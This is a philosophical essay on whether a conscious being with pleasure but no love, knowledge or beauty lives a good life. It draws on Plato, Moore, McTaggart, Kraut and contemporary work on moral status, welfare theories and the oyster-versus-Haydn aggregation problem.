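# Happiness without love, knowledge or beauty: whether such a life is good, and by whose values to judge it

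## The being and the questions asked about it

The value of a life that contains happiness and little else is an old problem in ethics. The simplest case is a possible being that is conscious and happy but loves nobody, has no real knowledge and finds nothing beautiful. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is well off, whether the world is better for containing it, and whether to judge its life by human values, its own values or some other standard. Plato raised a version of the problem in the fourth century BC, and the Cambridge philosophers G. E. Moore and J. M. E. McTaggart took it up again in the early twentieth century.

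The being in question, here called the happy being, is happy in a thin sense. Over a given stretch of its life, it feels more pleasure than pain. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in his encyclopedia entry *Hedonism*, finds this sense of "happy" in John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. It leaves open what pleasure is. Moore thought pleasure was a single feeling, something like a taste. Sidgwick thought an experience is pleasant because whoever has it likes it. The difference matters here because, on Sidgwick's view, even the dimmest creature that feels pleasure must already like something.

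### Three versions

Very different minds fit the description. A simple one is a creature that feels faint pleasure and does not reflect. McTaggart imagined such a creature in a book published in 1927, after his death. Its "oyster-like" life has very little consciousness and, at each moment, only slightly more pleasure than pain, and it goes on indefinitely.

The engineered version is a mind built to feel intense pleasure and nothing else. Plato described something close to its inner life in the dialogue *Philebus*, in a passage that Moore (1903) quotes at length in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory, knowledge and true opinion, he would be living the life of an oyster, unable to remember that he was ever pleased,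 to expect pleasure tomorrow or even to think that he is pleased now.

So Plato's oyster enjoys the greatest pleasures there are, while McTaggart's barely feels anything. Moore used Plato's passage to ask about pleasure of which nobody is conscious. The happy being falls outside that case because by definition it feels its pleasure, though it may lack the thought "I am pleased".

The alien version is a complex mind, content with pursuits foreign to us. It might spend centuries arranging slow vibrations in rock into long sequences, with steady satisfaction. It has no use for company, curiosity or anything a human would call beautiful. But it remembers and plans, and it must know how to do what it does. That skill may count as knowledge, and its pleasure in a finished sequence may be a sense of beauty. This makes the alien the hardest version to describe without reintroducing the knowledge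 and beauty it is supposed to lack.

The versions need separate treatment because an argument that works against one often fails against another. A critic can object that the simple creature's life is too faint to amount to much, but this objection doesn't apply to the engineered mind, whose pleasure can be made as strong as we like. Socrates's point about memory and anticipation applies to the engineered mind but not to the alien, which remembers its work from the last century. A person who finds the alien's life pointless may not understand it, but that explanation is much less plausible for the oyster because there is so little to understand about its life.

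### Why love, knowledge and beauty

One could remove many other things from a human life. Pluralists about welfare believe in several basic goods, and Heathwood lists the ones they often include: friendship, love, knowledge, health, achievement, aesthetic appreciation, freedom, intellectual activity, creative activity and moral virtue. Love, knowledge and beauty get special attention largely because of Moore and one of his early readers.

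In the sixth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, "The Ideal", Moore asked which things would be worth having if they existed by themselves, a procedure he called the method of absolute isolation. He answered that the most valuable things we know or can imagine are certain states of consciousness, namely "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". He doubted that anything else was nearly as valuable, and he thought this answer so obvious that it might sound like a platitude.

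Both of these goods involve more than a pleasant feeling. Moore thought the enjoyment of beauty consists of an emotion, an awareness of the qualities that make the object beautiful and, in the best cases, a true belief that the object is real. He held that these parts have little or no value separately but together make a whole worth far more than their sum, which he called an organic unity. To illustrate, he asked what value the emotion that belongs to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have if the person feeling it were conscious of neither the notes nor the relations between them. Love has the same parts, and its object, another person's mind, is itself good.

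Moore gave knowledge little or no value of its own but thought it essential to the highest goods. To test this, he imagined a single person who enjoys, for all eternity, the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company, none of which exists. He judged a universe that held only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and companions were real. It is worse partly because it lacks the scenery and the people but also, he insisted, simply because the person's belief is false.

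The economist John Maynard Keynes gave knowledge a more independent role than Moore did. He was a student at Cambridge when Moore's book came out, and it overwhelmed him. In *My Early Beliefs*, a 1938 memoir quoted at length on the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, he recalled that he and his friends "accepted Moore's religion" and "discarded his morals", meaning that they kept the doctrine about which states of mind are good but dropped the rules of conduct. They saw the main objects of life as love, the creation and enjoyment of beauty, and the pursuit of knowledge. Kremser (2018), in *Die Ethik des John Maynard Keynes*, a study that draws on Keynes's unpublished student papers, contrasts this view with Moore's, which valued knowledge only as a component of a good state of mind. Kremser also reports that in 1905 Keynes reserved the word "good" for states of mind and called the objects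 that inspire them merely "fit". The happy being is an awkward case for both thinkers. They located the greatest goods in states of mind, which the being has, but in its simple and engineered versions those states have hardly any object.

If Moore was right, nobody can remove one of the three goods without affecting the others. A being without knowledge also misses the best kinds of love and aesthetic enjoyment. A being with no sense of beauty misses much of love, because, according to Moore, the qualities we admire in people consist largely in their own appreciation of beautiful things. Once all three are gone, only the emotional part of his highest goods remains, and he could hardly think that this had great value alone. A philosopher who values love, knowledge and beauty separately can instead remove them one at a time and ask how much worse each removal makes the life.

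### Four questions

Someone who asks whether the happy being's life is good may be asking any of four things:

- Does the being have moral status? That is, does it count morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it?
- How high is its welfare, or well-being: how well does its life go for the being that lives it?
- Does its existence have impersonal value? Is it good, though not for anyone in particular, that such a being exists?
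- Should anyone create such a being, or prefer it to another that could exist in its place?

These questions can have different answers for the same being. Heathwood points out that when an undeserving person receives a benefit, his life goes better, though perhaps the world does not. Suppose a torturer escapes justice and enjoys a long, delightful retirement. He has moral status, so it would be wrong to torture him in turn. The retirement is good for him, but many people would deny that his enjoyment makes the world better, and hardly anyone would think that somebody ought to have arranged his retirement.

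The happy being has done nothing to earn or forfeit its pleasure, so the answers to these questions won't differ because of what it deserves, but they might differ for other reasons. Someone could think that the engineered mind is as well off as any mind could be and still think that its existence matters very little. It is also possible to hold that hurting it would be a serious wrong, even though nobody ever had a reason to make it.

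Moore would have resisted the distinction between welfare and impersonal value. As Kremser explains, he argued against egoists that a thing can belong to me but its goodness can't, so there are no private goods. His praise of love and beauty is therefore a claim about impersonal value. Anyone who cites it to show that the happy being is badly off must also assume that a life with little impersonal value is of little benefit to the one who lives it. The example of the torturer's retirement casts doubt on that assumption.

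### Four theories of welfare

Philosophers have answered the question about welfare most systematically. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for anyone and only pain is bad. According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the subject gets what it wants. According to objective-list theory, several things, such as love and knowledge, are good for a subject whether or not it wants them. Perfectionism is the view that a subject does well by developing and using the capacities of its nature.

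A woman practises a piano part until she plays it just right. For a hedonist, this benefits her only through the pleasure it brings her. A desire theorist counts the success itself as a benefit, provided she wanted it. An objective-list theorist may count her achievement and her grasp of the music even if she cares for neither, and a perfectionist counts the exercise of her abilities.

Here is how each theory, taken at face value, would judge the three versions of the happy being.

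| Theory | Simple version | Alien version | Engineered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Barely well off at any moment; more in total the longer it lives | Well off, in proportion to its pleasure | Extremely well off |
| Desire theory | Barely well off, if it wants anything at all | Well off, if its pursuits succeed | Well off if it wants its pleasure; otherwise no benefit |
| Objective-list theory | Badly off | Without three major goods; perhaps rich in others, such as achievement | Badly off, except for pleasure if the list includes it |
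| Perfectionism | Well off, if faint pleasure is all its nature allows | Well off, if its pursuits use its capacities fully | Unclear, since it may have no capacity except for feeling |

Some of these entries depend on details that the definitions leave open. If pleasure is a bare feeling, as Moore thought, the simple and engineered versions might feel it without wanting anything, and their lives would contain nothing good according to desire theory. If pleasure involves liking what one feels, each of them has at least something it favours. The objective-list row depends just as heavily on what the list includes. A philosopher who listed only love, knowledge and beauty would have to score all three versions at zero, but nobody who counts pleasure as a good would do so.

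Hedonists also disagree among themselves. Jeremy Bentham appears to have measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration alone, and the engineered mind would score very well by that measure. Mill added quality and ranked the pleasures of intellect and feeling above those of mere sensation, so the engineered mind would score lower by his.

Each row also applies a single theory to an oyster, an alien and an artefact. Philosophers call this assumption invariabilism. Variabilists reject it and judge different kinds of mind by different theories.

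### The judge

All these verdicts come from human beings, who have values of their own, which raises the question of what standing those values have. Realism about value is the view that some things are good regardless of what any actual or possible judge values. Anti-realists deny this, but many of them think a thing can still be good relative to what some judge, human or not, cares about.

Moore was a realist. According to Kremser, he held that people desire a thing because it is good, and that their desire does not make it good. He treated beauty the same way, defining the beautiful as anything whose admiring contemplation is good in itself. Whether something is beautiful therefore does not depend on whether it excites particular feelings in particular people. If the alien delights in its sequences and they are not beautiful, it commits what Moore called an error of taste, which he thought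 worthless at best and in most cases a positive evil. If they are beautiful in a way no human has noticed, then the alien already had a sense of beauty and our description of it was wrong.

Disputes about who should judge the happy being tend to confuse authority (whose values, if anyone's, settle whether the life is good) with knowledge (what a given judge can find out). A realist can deny that any judge's values settle the matter and still worry that humans are badly placed to see what is good in an alien's life. Someone who gives the being's own values complete authority has a different worry, that we might never learn what those values are.

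Keynes's memoir suggests how hard it can be for a realist to know what is good. His circle believed that they knew which states of mind were good by direct intuition, which it was useless to argue about. In practice, he recalled, those who spoke with the greatest appearance of conviction won. Moore was a master at this and would greet a remark with a gasp of incredulity that left no reply possible. These were friends from one university comparing states of mind they had all experienced, and none of them had any such experience of an oyster's life.

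In *The Ideal*, Moore granted that something utterly unknown might be better than any good we know, though he saw no reason to suppose that anything would be better than a state of things that included the known goods as well. His ranking covers only what we know or can imagine. If the alien's contentment contains a good that no human has ever imagined, we can't use the ranking to judge how much that good is worth.

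## Whether the being counts morally

Different philosophers have based moral status, the standing to be wronged, on consciousness, the capacity for pleasure or pain, desire or agency, or reason. By definition, the happy being is conscious and feels pleasure. It may also want things, act or reason, depending on how we imagine it.

### Consciousness and feeling

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that any being with the capacity for consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being, has at least minimal moral status, and that a being that will never have this capacity has none. To support this, he imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless the driver steers it into five zombies, which are near-duplicates of humans with no inner life. Most of the people Chalmers polled would steer into the zombies. But when the choice is between killing one conscious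 chicken and killing a planet of zombies, people are split, and his own intuition wavers. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers adds that in practice he would kill the chicken, because even a small chance that zombies matter makes destroying a planet of them too great a risk.

These reactions are stronger evidence that consciousness matters than that only conscious beings matter. The second claim isn't needed here, since the happy being is conscious. Chalmers claims only tentatively that consciousness is enough for moral status, but he says without that hesitation that the capacity for pleasure or suffering is enough.

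An older view holds that moral status depends only on whether a being can feel. Jeremy Bentham thought the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being incapable of suffering or enjoyment has no interests to take into account.

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies reaches a similar view by arguing from welfare. He assumes that the beings with moral status are exactly those whose lives can go well or badly for them. Nothing can be good for a being that is indifferent to everything, so a being with welfare must have some favourable attitude that gives it a reason to act. He argues that an attitude can give it such a reason only by disposing it to feel pleasure in something. A being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure therefore has no welfare and no moral status.

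The happy being easily meets this requirement. Smithies doesn't require desires or the ability to move, since he thinks a primitive creature without either might still feel pleasure that makes its life better. His argument shows only that feeling is necessary for moral status. To conclude that the happy being has moral status, we also need feeling to be sufficient, which is less controversial. Andrew Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, reports that nearly everyone accepts both that pleasure is good for whoever feels it and that having welfare is enough for moral status.

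Lee also describes a mind very close to the engineered version. He calls it Happy, and it can have only one experience, a state of pleasure. Lee argues that Happy has welfare, though someone might object that a being whose condition can never improve or worsen can't have any. His reason is that anyone calculating the average welfare in the world would have to include Happy. It is a strange being to have obligations towards, though, because nobody can comfort it or hurt it, and about all anyone could do is end its existence or keep it going.

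Lee thinks that consciousness, rather than pleasure in particular, gives a being a welfare level. He compares Happy with Zero, a mind that experiences only a neutral grey. Zero's welfare is always zero, but it still has a welfare level, just as a photon has an electric charge of zero while the number three has no charge value at all. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, similarly distinguishes a life whose value to its owner is exactly zero from a life that has no such value at all, and he thinks a zombie's life is the second kind. Suppose God will turn you into a zombie tomorrow but promises you 900 years of riches and achievements afterwards. The promise is no consolation if you care only about your own well-being.

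### A mind without pleasure

The happy being has feeling and little else. Chalmers's best-known example is the opposite case, a being he calls a Vulcan after the unemotional people of *Star Trek*. A Vulcan sees, hears and thinks, and it may want to advance science or help those around it, but nothing ever feels good or bad to it. Chalmers asks whether it would be permissible to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. He thinks that this would be monstrous and that a Vulcan matters about as much as an ordinary human.

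Chalmers supports this intuition by imagining humans whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how removing their last trace of feeling could make them stop mattering. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than passionate people, which Chalmers also finds monstrous. The argument is good but not decisive, because someone who ties moral status to feeling can say that any amount of feeling is enough to count fully. Zero is a natural threshold if nothing can be good or bad for a being without feeling.

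Smithies finds the intuition about the commuter compelling but distrusts it. Destroying a rainforest to shorten a commute would also be monstrous, yet a rainforest has no moral status and matters because of what it does for beings that do. He then imagines a simpler Vulcan, which he calls the Blob. It drifts along the ocean floor, has sensations and simple thoughts such as "That is red", and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. The Blob meets Chalmers's definition of a Vulcan, but it is hard to think of anything that would be good or bad for it.

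In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) answers the comparison with the rainforest by imagining a world where no being with feelings values Vulcans. Killing them there to provide treats for hamsters still seems wrong to him. But he doubts that consciousness alone explains why, since a sea creature that experienced only a low, muffled tone would matter very little, if at all. Together, the Blob and the sea creature suggest that we are impressed mostly by the Vulcan's goals and judgement, which the simple and engineered versions of the happy being lack.

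### Desire, agency and reason

Philosophers disagree about whether a Vulcan can want anything. Chalmers thinks it can, because it judges some goals important and pursues them, and because neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems for wanting from those for liking. Smithies replies with an example from Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on every radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he takes no pleasure in the thought of a playing radio. The disposition explains why he turns radios on but gives him no reason to do so, and Smithies concludes that he doesn't really desire that they be on. By this standard, the Vulcan has no desires even though it pursues goals.

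If moral status required desire, the status of the happy being would depend on whether, as Sidgwick thought, feeling pleasure involves liking something. If it doesn't, the oyster and the engineered mind may want nothing, in which case they would have no moral status. A mind in bliss would then have no more status than a stone, which seems to me a good reason to doubt that desire is necessary.

Agency without feeling raises the opposite problem, since too many things may have it. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist about to cut open a small robot while its mother, also a robot, begs for its life. Neither robot has any experiences, but Kagan suggests that both may still count morally. Kriegel responds that rearranging a collection of metal plates doesn't harm it. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini defend a view similar to Kagan's, arguing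 that artificial language agents can have well-being without consciousness. Veit rejects this conclusion in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* Joshua Shepherd observes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* that few philosophers think moral significance is possible without consciousness.

Immanuel Kant set a stricter test in the *Groundwork* (1785), where he held that rational beings are ends in themselves and that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means. He opposed cruelty to animals mainly because it weakens the sympathy people need in dealing with one another. On this view, the oyster and the engineered mind have no moral status, whatever they feel, but the alien does if its centuries of planning involve choosing ends for reasons.

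On this view, someone who tortured an unreasoning creature would not wrong the creature. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, tries to avoid this result in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when we pursue our ends, we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing just because it is good for us, and that we must do the same for any creature for which things can be good or bad. Her argument restores the happy being's moral status, but because of its feelings rather than its reason.

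### Welfare without autonomy

Mogensen thinks that welfare and autonomy can each give a being moral status without the other. His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges fairly accurately what matters, understands her situation and didn't acquire her values through manipulation. Mogensen thinks this is enough for autonomy, and none of it requires feeling. But he argues that nothing can be good for someone who feels nothing about it, and Artemis feels nothing about anything, so nothing in her life is good or bad for her.

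Mogensen argues that we can wrong Artemis even if she has no welfare. He borrows Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which concerns the welfare of others, and the morality of respect, which protects the authority of rational agents over their own lives. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew even if the protein would do her good, and just as wrong if her reasons for avoiding meat have nothing to do with her own benefit. Since respect for her choices goes beyond concern for what benefits her, Mogensen concludes that we can owe it to Artemis too. The weakest step is probably the claim that Artemis has no welfare. Philosophers who think that achieving your goals benefits you whatever you feel will disagree, and Mogensen admits that he won't convince everyone.

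The simple and engineered versions of the happy being have welfare without autonomy. Like many animals, they would fall under the morality of humanity alone, so they would have less protection than autonomous beings. Nobody needs the oyster's consent to move it to warmer water, and a technician who strengthened the engineered mind's pleasure wouldn't override any decision it had made.

Whether such a being also loses protection against being harmed for the benefit of others is a separate question. Robert Nozick considered the view "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Taken literally, it would permit someone to destroy the happy being whenever this produced slightly more pleasure elsewhere. Nozick doubted that this was adequate even for animals, and Mogensen's argument doesn't require it. The fact that a being feels can justify limits on what we may do to it, without any appeal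 to a right to run its own life.

The happy being may have a stronger claim to help than Artemis. Mogensen points out that someone who asks us for money to buy food has a claim on us that they wouldn't have if they wanted the money for their church, even if they care more about the church. Duties of aid seem to depend specifically on welfare. So the oyster could have a claim to our help that Artemis lacks, though a small one if there is little we could do for it. The alien, which has both feelings and projects, could claim both help and non-interference.

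### The same pain

Suppose a human and a simple creature each have a mild ache. The aches are equally intense, will last an hour and have no after-effects. We have one dose of painkiller. The engineered mind can't be part of this example because it feels only pleasure.

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests implies that we might as well toss a coin, because equal pains count equally, no matter who has them. He accepts that the same treatment can make some creatures suffer more than others. A slap that makes a baby cry may barely hurt a horse, and a human patient may suffer more than an animal because she dreads what is coming. But these differences don't arise in our case, where the suffering is equal.

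Kagan would give the painkiller to the human. He thinks moral status comes in degrees that depend on psychological capacities such as self-awareness, planning and abstract thought, and that the same harm counts for less in a being of lower status. Suppose, for illustration, that the human has a status of 1 and the creature a status of 0.1. Then a ten-unit ache counts as ten in the human and one in the creature, and the creature should get the dose only if its ache is more than ten times as bad as the human's. Chalmers similarly says that ants, if minimally conscious, may have only minimal moral status.

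Kagan's main argument starts from the widely held view that it matters more to help those who are worse off. A mouse has far less welfare than a typical human, so if its welfare counted fully, we would apparently have to direct a huge share of our resources to mice. Kagan finds this absurd and avoids it by giving the mouse's welfare less weight. The oyster would make the problem worse, since its welfare at any moment is barely above zero.

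A utilitarian like Singer avoids the problem by giving no special priority to the worse off, and Tatjana Višak avoids it by denying that simpler animals have a lower capacity for welfare. Kagan's view also has the awkward consequence that if the alien's capacities far exceed ours, its headache should count for more than an equal human headache.

Singer has the better argument about pain. An ache is bad because of how it feels, so if two aches feel the same, it makes no difference that only one of the sufferers can do algebra. We are probably tempted to favour the human largely because we doubt that an oyster could ache as we do. Some of the temptation may also come from loyalty to our own species, which Bernard Williams defended, but that loyalty is a reason for humans to take sides and doesn't show that the creature's pain matters less.

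### Facing death

Suppose the human and the simple creature will both die unless we help, and we can save only one. Equal consideration is no longer much help in choosing between them, because we first have to know whether their interests in surviving are equal.

Few people would accept that we should save the oyster rather than the human, but this follows from the simple view that each loses the good its future would have contained. Say the human would have lived another forty years, each worth ten units of welfare, and the oyster another million years, each worth a hundredth of a unit. The human then loses 400 units and the oyster 10,000.

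Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests, from *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), offers a principled way to resist it. The strength of a being's present interest in its future depends on how much good that future contains and how closely the being's present mind is tied to its later one. These ties include memories, intentions that the later self carries out, and hopes that it sees fulfilled. McMahan discounts the future good when the ties are weak. If the human's ties have an average strength of 0.8 and the oyster's 0.001, the human's interest in surviving is 320 and the oyster's is 10.

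The ache needed no such discount because it was happening now, to a mind that already existed. Death is therefore a harder case. To compare the two deaths, we need to know how good each future would be, how strong the ties are and whether they should matter at all.

Even with McMahan's discount, the oyster's interest might exceed the human's. If the strength of the oyster's ties to its future stayed at 0.001 however far ahead we looked, a life a hundred times longer would give it an interest of 1,000, more than three times the human's. The human's interest remains greater however long the oyster lives only if the oyster's ties are absent or fade quickly with time. If they halved every year, an endless life would give the oyster an interest no greater than two undiscounted years of its faint pleasure. Discounting its future this steeply may well be right for a creature that can't remember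 yesterday or look forward to tomorrow.

But the discount seems more questionable when applied to the engineered mind. Its ties to its future may be as weak as the oyster's, yet every moment it loses would have been ecstatic. If all that matters is whether the same subject would be there to enjoy the future, it loses an enormous amount. McMahan would say that it loses little, because its present mind is so weakly connected to the one that would have enjoyed those moments. I find this hard to accept in full, though it is also hard to explain what the engineered mind loses from its own point of view, since it never had any idea of a future.

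Autonomy gives the human further protection, at least against killing. Mogensen observes that killing a happy person seems about as wrong as killing a depressed one, although the happy person loses far more. Following McMahan, he explains this by the respect we owe persons, which doesn't depend on how good their lives are. It is less clear that this respect should also determine whom we rescue. None of this counts against the alien. Its memories and plans tie it closely to its later self, so on McMahan's account its death could be far worse for it than a human's death is for the human.

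The happy being's moral status gives us reasons not to hurt it and perhaps to keep it alive, but it doesn't show that its life is good. Lee imagines Happy's counterpart, Unhappy, a mind that is always in pain. Unhappy has moral status on the same grounds as Happy, but its life is terrible.

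## Whether pleasure alone can make a life good

Lee's two minds, Happy and Unhappy, differ only in how their lives feel. If Happy's life is good, pleasure alone must be enough to make a life good. This could be true even if hedonism is false. Someone can think that friendship benefits people beyond the pleasure it gives them, and still grant that a life of pure pleasure is good, though it lacks something. The best-known arguments compare a life of pleasure with a rich human life, and they are much better at showing that the life of pleasure lacks something than that it isn't good at all.

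### Pleasure without memory or belief

Socrates's argument in the *Philebus* depends on the assumption that Protarchus would keep the greatest pleasures even without memory or knowledge. A hedonist would normally say that memory is valuable because we enjoy looking back, but here Protarchus loses no pleasure by losing it. If he is still worse off, memory must be valuable for some other reason. When Socrates asks whether such a life is desirable, Protarchus says only that the argument has left him speechless.

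A more stubborn hedonist than Protarchus could have answered that he would lose nothing by not knowing he was pleased. Someone absorbed in a song rarely thinks "I am pleased", and she doesn't seem to enjoy it less. Losing memory is more disturbing, though partly because we imagine losing our own. Unlike an oyster, Protarchus has a past he cares about and would have to give up.

In *Hedonism*, Moore used the passage to make a narrower argument, which distinguishes pleasure from our consciousness of it. If pleasure alone is good as an end, he argued, it is just as good when nobody is conscious of it. But hardly anyone would think unconscious pleasure worth pursuing for its own sake, so some consciousness must be part of what is good. Moore added that even if pleasure and consciousness always occur together, a hedonist would still have to treat the consciousness as a mere means.

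Hedonists can reply that unconscious pleasure is impossible. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defines pleasures as experiences that attract us solely because of how they feel, and a pleasure in this sense can't exist without consciousness. Even if Moore's argument succeeds, it shows only that the good is pleasure together with consciousness of it. The happy being has both, and nothing in the argument implies that it also needs love, knowledge or beauty.

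### McTaggart's oyster

McTaggart's simple creature appears in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*. The philosopher C. D. Broad, who edited the book, explains in *Editor's Preface* (1927) that he had to print its later parts from a draft McTaggart hadn't finished revising. Broad later discussed the argument at length in *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy* (1938).

McTaggart thought it self-evident that the value of otherwise alike valuable states varies with how long they seem to last. (He wrote "seem" because he believed that time was unreal.) He inferred that a faint good can surpass any stronger good of finite length by lasting long enough. A million years of brilliant human life would therefore be worth less than a sufficiently long oyster-like life.

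Suppose a human life is worth 100 units a year and lasts 80 years, for a total of 8,000. An oyster whose pleasure is worth 0.01 units a year reaches that total after 800,000 years. After 800 billion years, it has a million times as much. Extending the human life to a million years raises its total to 100 million units, but the oyster still catches up after 10 billion years.

McTaggart was not a hedonist. Bieber (2014), in *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart*, describes him as an ideal utilitarian who thought love had a "unique and supreme" value. So adding love and knowledge to the list of goods isn't enough to avoid the conclusion about the oyster. If the oyster's pleasure has some value and that value keeps adding up, a long enough oyster life will have more total value than any finite human life.

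McTaggart knew that many people would choose the brilliant life, and he thought two mistakes explained why. People can imagine the difference in quality between the lives much more easily than the difference between two enormous lengths of time, and they care too little about events in the very distant future, such as the end of the brilliant life.

Broad agreed that people make these mistakes but thought the inference was faulty anyway. A principle about states that differ only in duration doesn't apply to states that also differ in intensity. Broad was willing to add a principle that when two states contain the same kinds of good at constant strengths, the weaker state will be worth more if it lasts long enough. But even this principle doesn't cover the oyster, because a human life contains reasoning and self-knowledge, which an oyster's presumably lacks, and also has a pattern over time.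 Broad compared the human life to an opera and the oyster's to a single note on a tin whistle, played with hardly any variation. He doubted that it would be a mistake to choose even fifty brilliant years over a billion years as a moderately happy oyster.

The comparison with an opera explains well why a year of human life is worth more than a year of an oyster's life, but it is less clear why no number of oyster years could make up the difference.

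### Haydn and muzak

Roger Crisp presented the same choice in a 1997 book on Mill, in a passage reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

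Most people still want to be Haydn, but partly for reasons unrelated to his welfare. His music has delighted other people for more than two centuries, and we may want to be the person who gave it to them. A fair test would compare only how good each life is for the one who lives it. Haydn still seems better off on that test, but less obviously.

Derek Parfit compares two possible futures for himself, rather than the lives of an oyster and a composer. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) is mainly about how many people there should be, and it imagines people whose lives contain nothing bad but offer only muzak and potatoes. In one of Parfit's two futures, the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another hundred years with an extremely high quality of life. In the other, the Drab Eternity, he would live forever on muzak and potatoes, and each day would be just worth living.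 Parfit thought the Century would be better for him and that no amount of the Drab Eternity could match it.

This case makes it harder to attribute our reaction to the oyster's primitive mind. In the Drab Eternity, Parfit would presumably still remember yesterday and expect tomorrow. If the endless life is worse even for him, the reason can't simply be that whoever lives it has no sense of lasting through time.

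### Four ways to resist the sum

In a pair of lectures at Stanford, Richard Kraut took up McTaggart's comparison between a human and an oyster, and gave the human a life of normal length. In *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017), he describes four ways to avoid the conclusion that the oyster eventually does better.

One response is to deny that the oyster's pleasures add up. The oyster may want to eat now, but it doesn't want to eat tomorrow, because it has no conception of itself as something that endures. Perhaps it has a good today and another good tomorrow without ever having more good overall. But the same reasoning would imply that a thousand years of constant pain is no worse for such a creature than a single day of it. That is very hard to believe, and someone deciding whether to rescue the creature can add up its pains even if the creature can't.

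Pleasure might instead stop being good for the oyster after a certain time. If this happened after 1,000 years, the oyster would never get more than 10 units of welfare. But the year after the cut-off would feel exactly like the year before it, so it is hard to see why only the earlier year would count.

The third option replaces the sudden cut-off with a gradual decline. Suppose each oyster year is worth 0.999 of the year before, starting from 0.01 units. The total is then at most

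0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 10.

The oyster never gets more than the human gets in about five weeks, however long it lives. Broad suggested a similar rule, under which a state that has lasted for time *t* has value V(1 − e^(−bt)), where V and b are constants. The value keeps rising but never reaches V.

But the decline has to be steep enough to keep the total from passing 8,000. If each year is worth less than the year before by under one part in 800,000, the limit is above 8,000 and the oyster still overtakes the human. With some kinds of decline, there is no limit. If the second year is worth half as much as the first, the third year a third as much as the first, and so on, the total grows forever and eventually reaches 8,000, although the number of years this takes has more than 347,000 digits.

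We also need a reason for the decline. People tire of repeated pleasures because they remember the earlier ones, but the oyster remembers nothing, so its pleasure is just as fresh in the millionth year. Hooker instead thinks each kind of good adds less to a life that already has plenty of it, so a successful person with no friends would gain more from a friendship than from another success. This is plausible for humans, and it might apply to a creature that has had nothing but pleasure for a million years. But it doesn't establish that there is a limit, or that the limit is lower than the value of a human life. Pain is a problem here too, since few people would accept that the millionth year of an ache hardly matters.

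### Goods that outrank other goods

Kraut prefers the fourth option, which he traces to Plato and Aristotle. On this view, some goods are of a higher order than others, and enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. He compares the two lives to two students. One who writes C papers is a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers, no matter how many C papers there are.

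McTaggart had considered and rejected a similar view. According to Broad, he thought it ridiculous to suppose that the smallest increase in love could be worth more than any increase in happiness. But this objection doesn't refute Kraut's weaker claim that *enough* of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. That claim allows Kraut to give up a minute with a friend for a long, pleasant bath.

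Kraut's comparison with students isn't much help, however. We grade students mainly on how good they are at the subject, and another C paper doesn't show that a student is any better at it. Welfare seems different, because if a day of mild pleasure benefits the oyster, another day presumably benefits it again.

He also says that his view needs no explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and what the great goods of human life are like, and he thinks this experience makes it self-evident that no length of the taste could match enough of those goods. His experience does support the claim that an hour with people he loves is better than an hour of a mildly pleasant taste. But the dispute is about whether a much longer pleasure could make up the difference, and he can't judge that from experience, because nobody has felt a mild pleasure for 800,000 years.

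A more serious difficulty comes from *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that recommends the oyster's life. It moves from Haydn's life to the oyster's in small steps. Living 87 years with a little less welfare each day seems better than living 77 years as Haydn. Living 150 years with slightly less daily welfare again seems better still, and so on. If each life in the series is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the oyster's life is better than Haydn's.

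With the figures used earlier, the same series starts with the human life at 100 units a year. Each step lowers the yearly value by 5 per cent and lengthens the life by as much as we like. After 180 steps, the yearly value is below 0.01 and we have reached the oyster. If Kraut is right that no amount of the oyster's life could equal the human's, then at some step no extra length could make up for the loss of 5 per cent. Otherwise we would have to say that one life can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

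A reader commenting on the post suggests that the break might come where self-awareness disappears, somewhere between Haydn and the oyster, because we lose a distinct good there rather than 5 per cent of the same one. This is the best answer Kraut could give. But self-awareness, love and knowledge all diminish gradually, so the last creature that has a little of them is barely different from the first that has none. It would be odd if a finite life with that little could be better than an endless life with none.

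Our ordinary choices also seem to fit McTaggart's view better than Kraut's. The post quotes the economist David Friedman, who says he would accept a very slightly higher chance of a heart attack for a chocolate sundae. If the great goods of his remaining life outranked any number of sundaes, it is hard to see how a sundae could be worth even a tiny risk of losing them all. Kraut might reply that sundaes are part of a rich human life, or that one good can outrank another even if a small chance of the first does not outrank the second. With the second reply, he would have to give up the usual practice of multiplying a loss by its probability.

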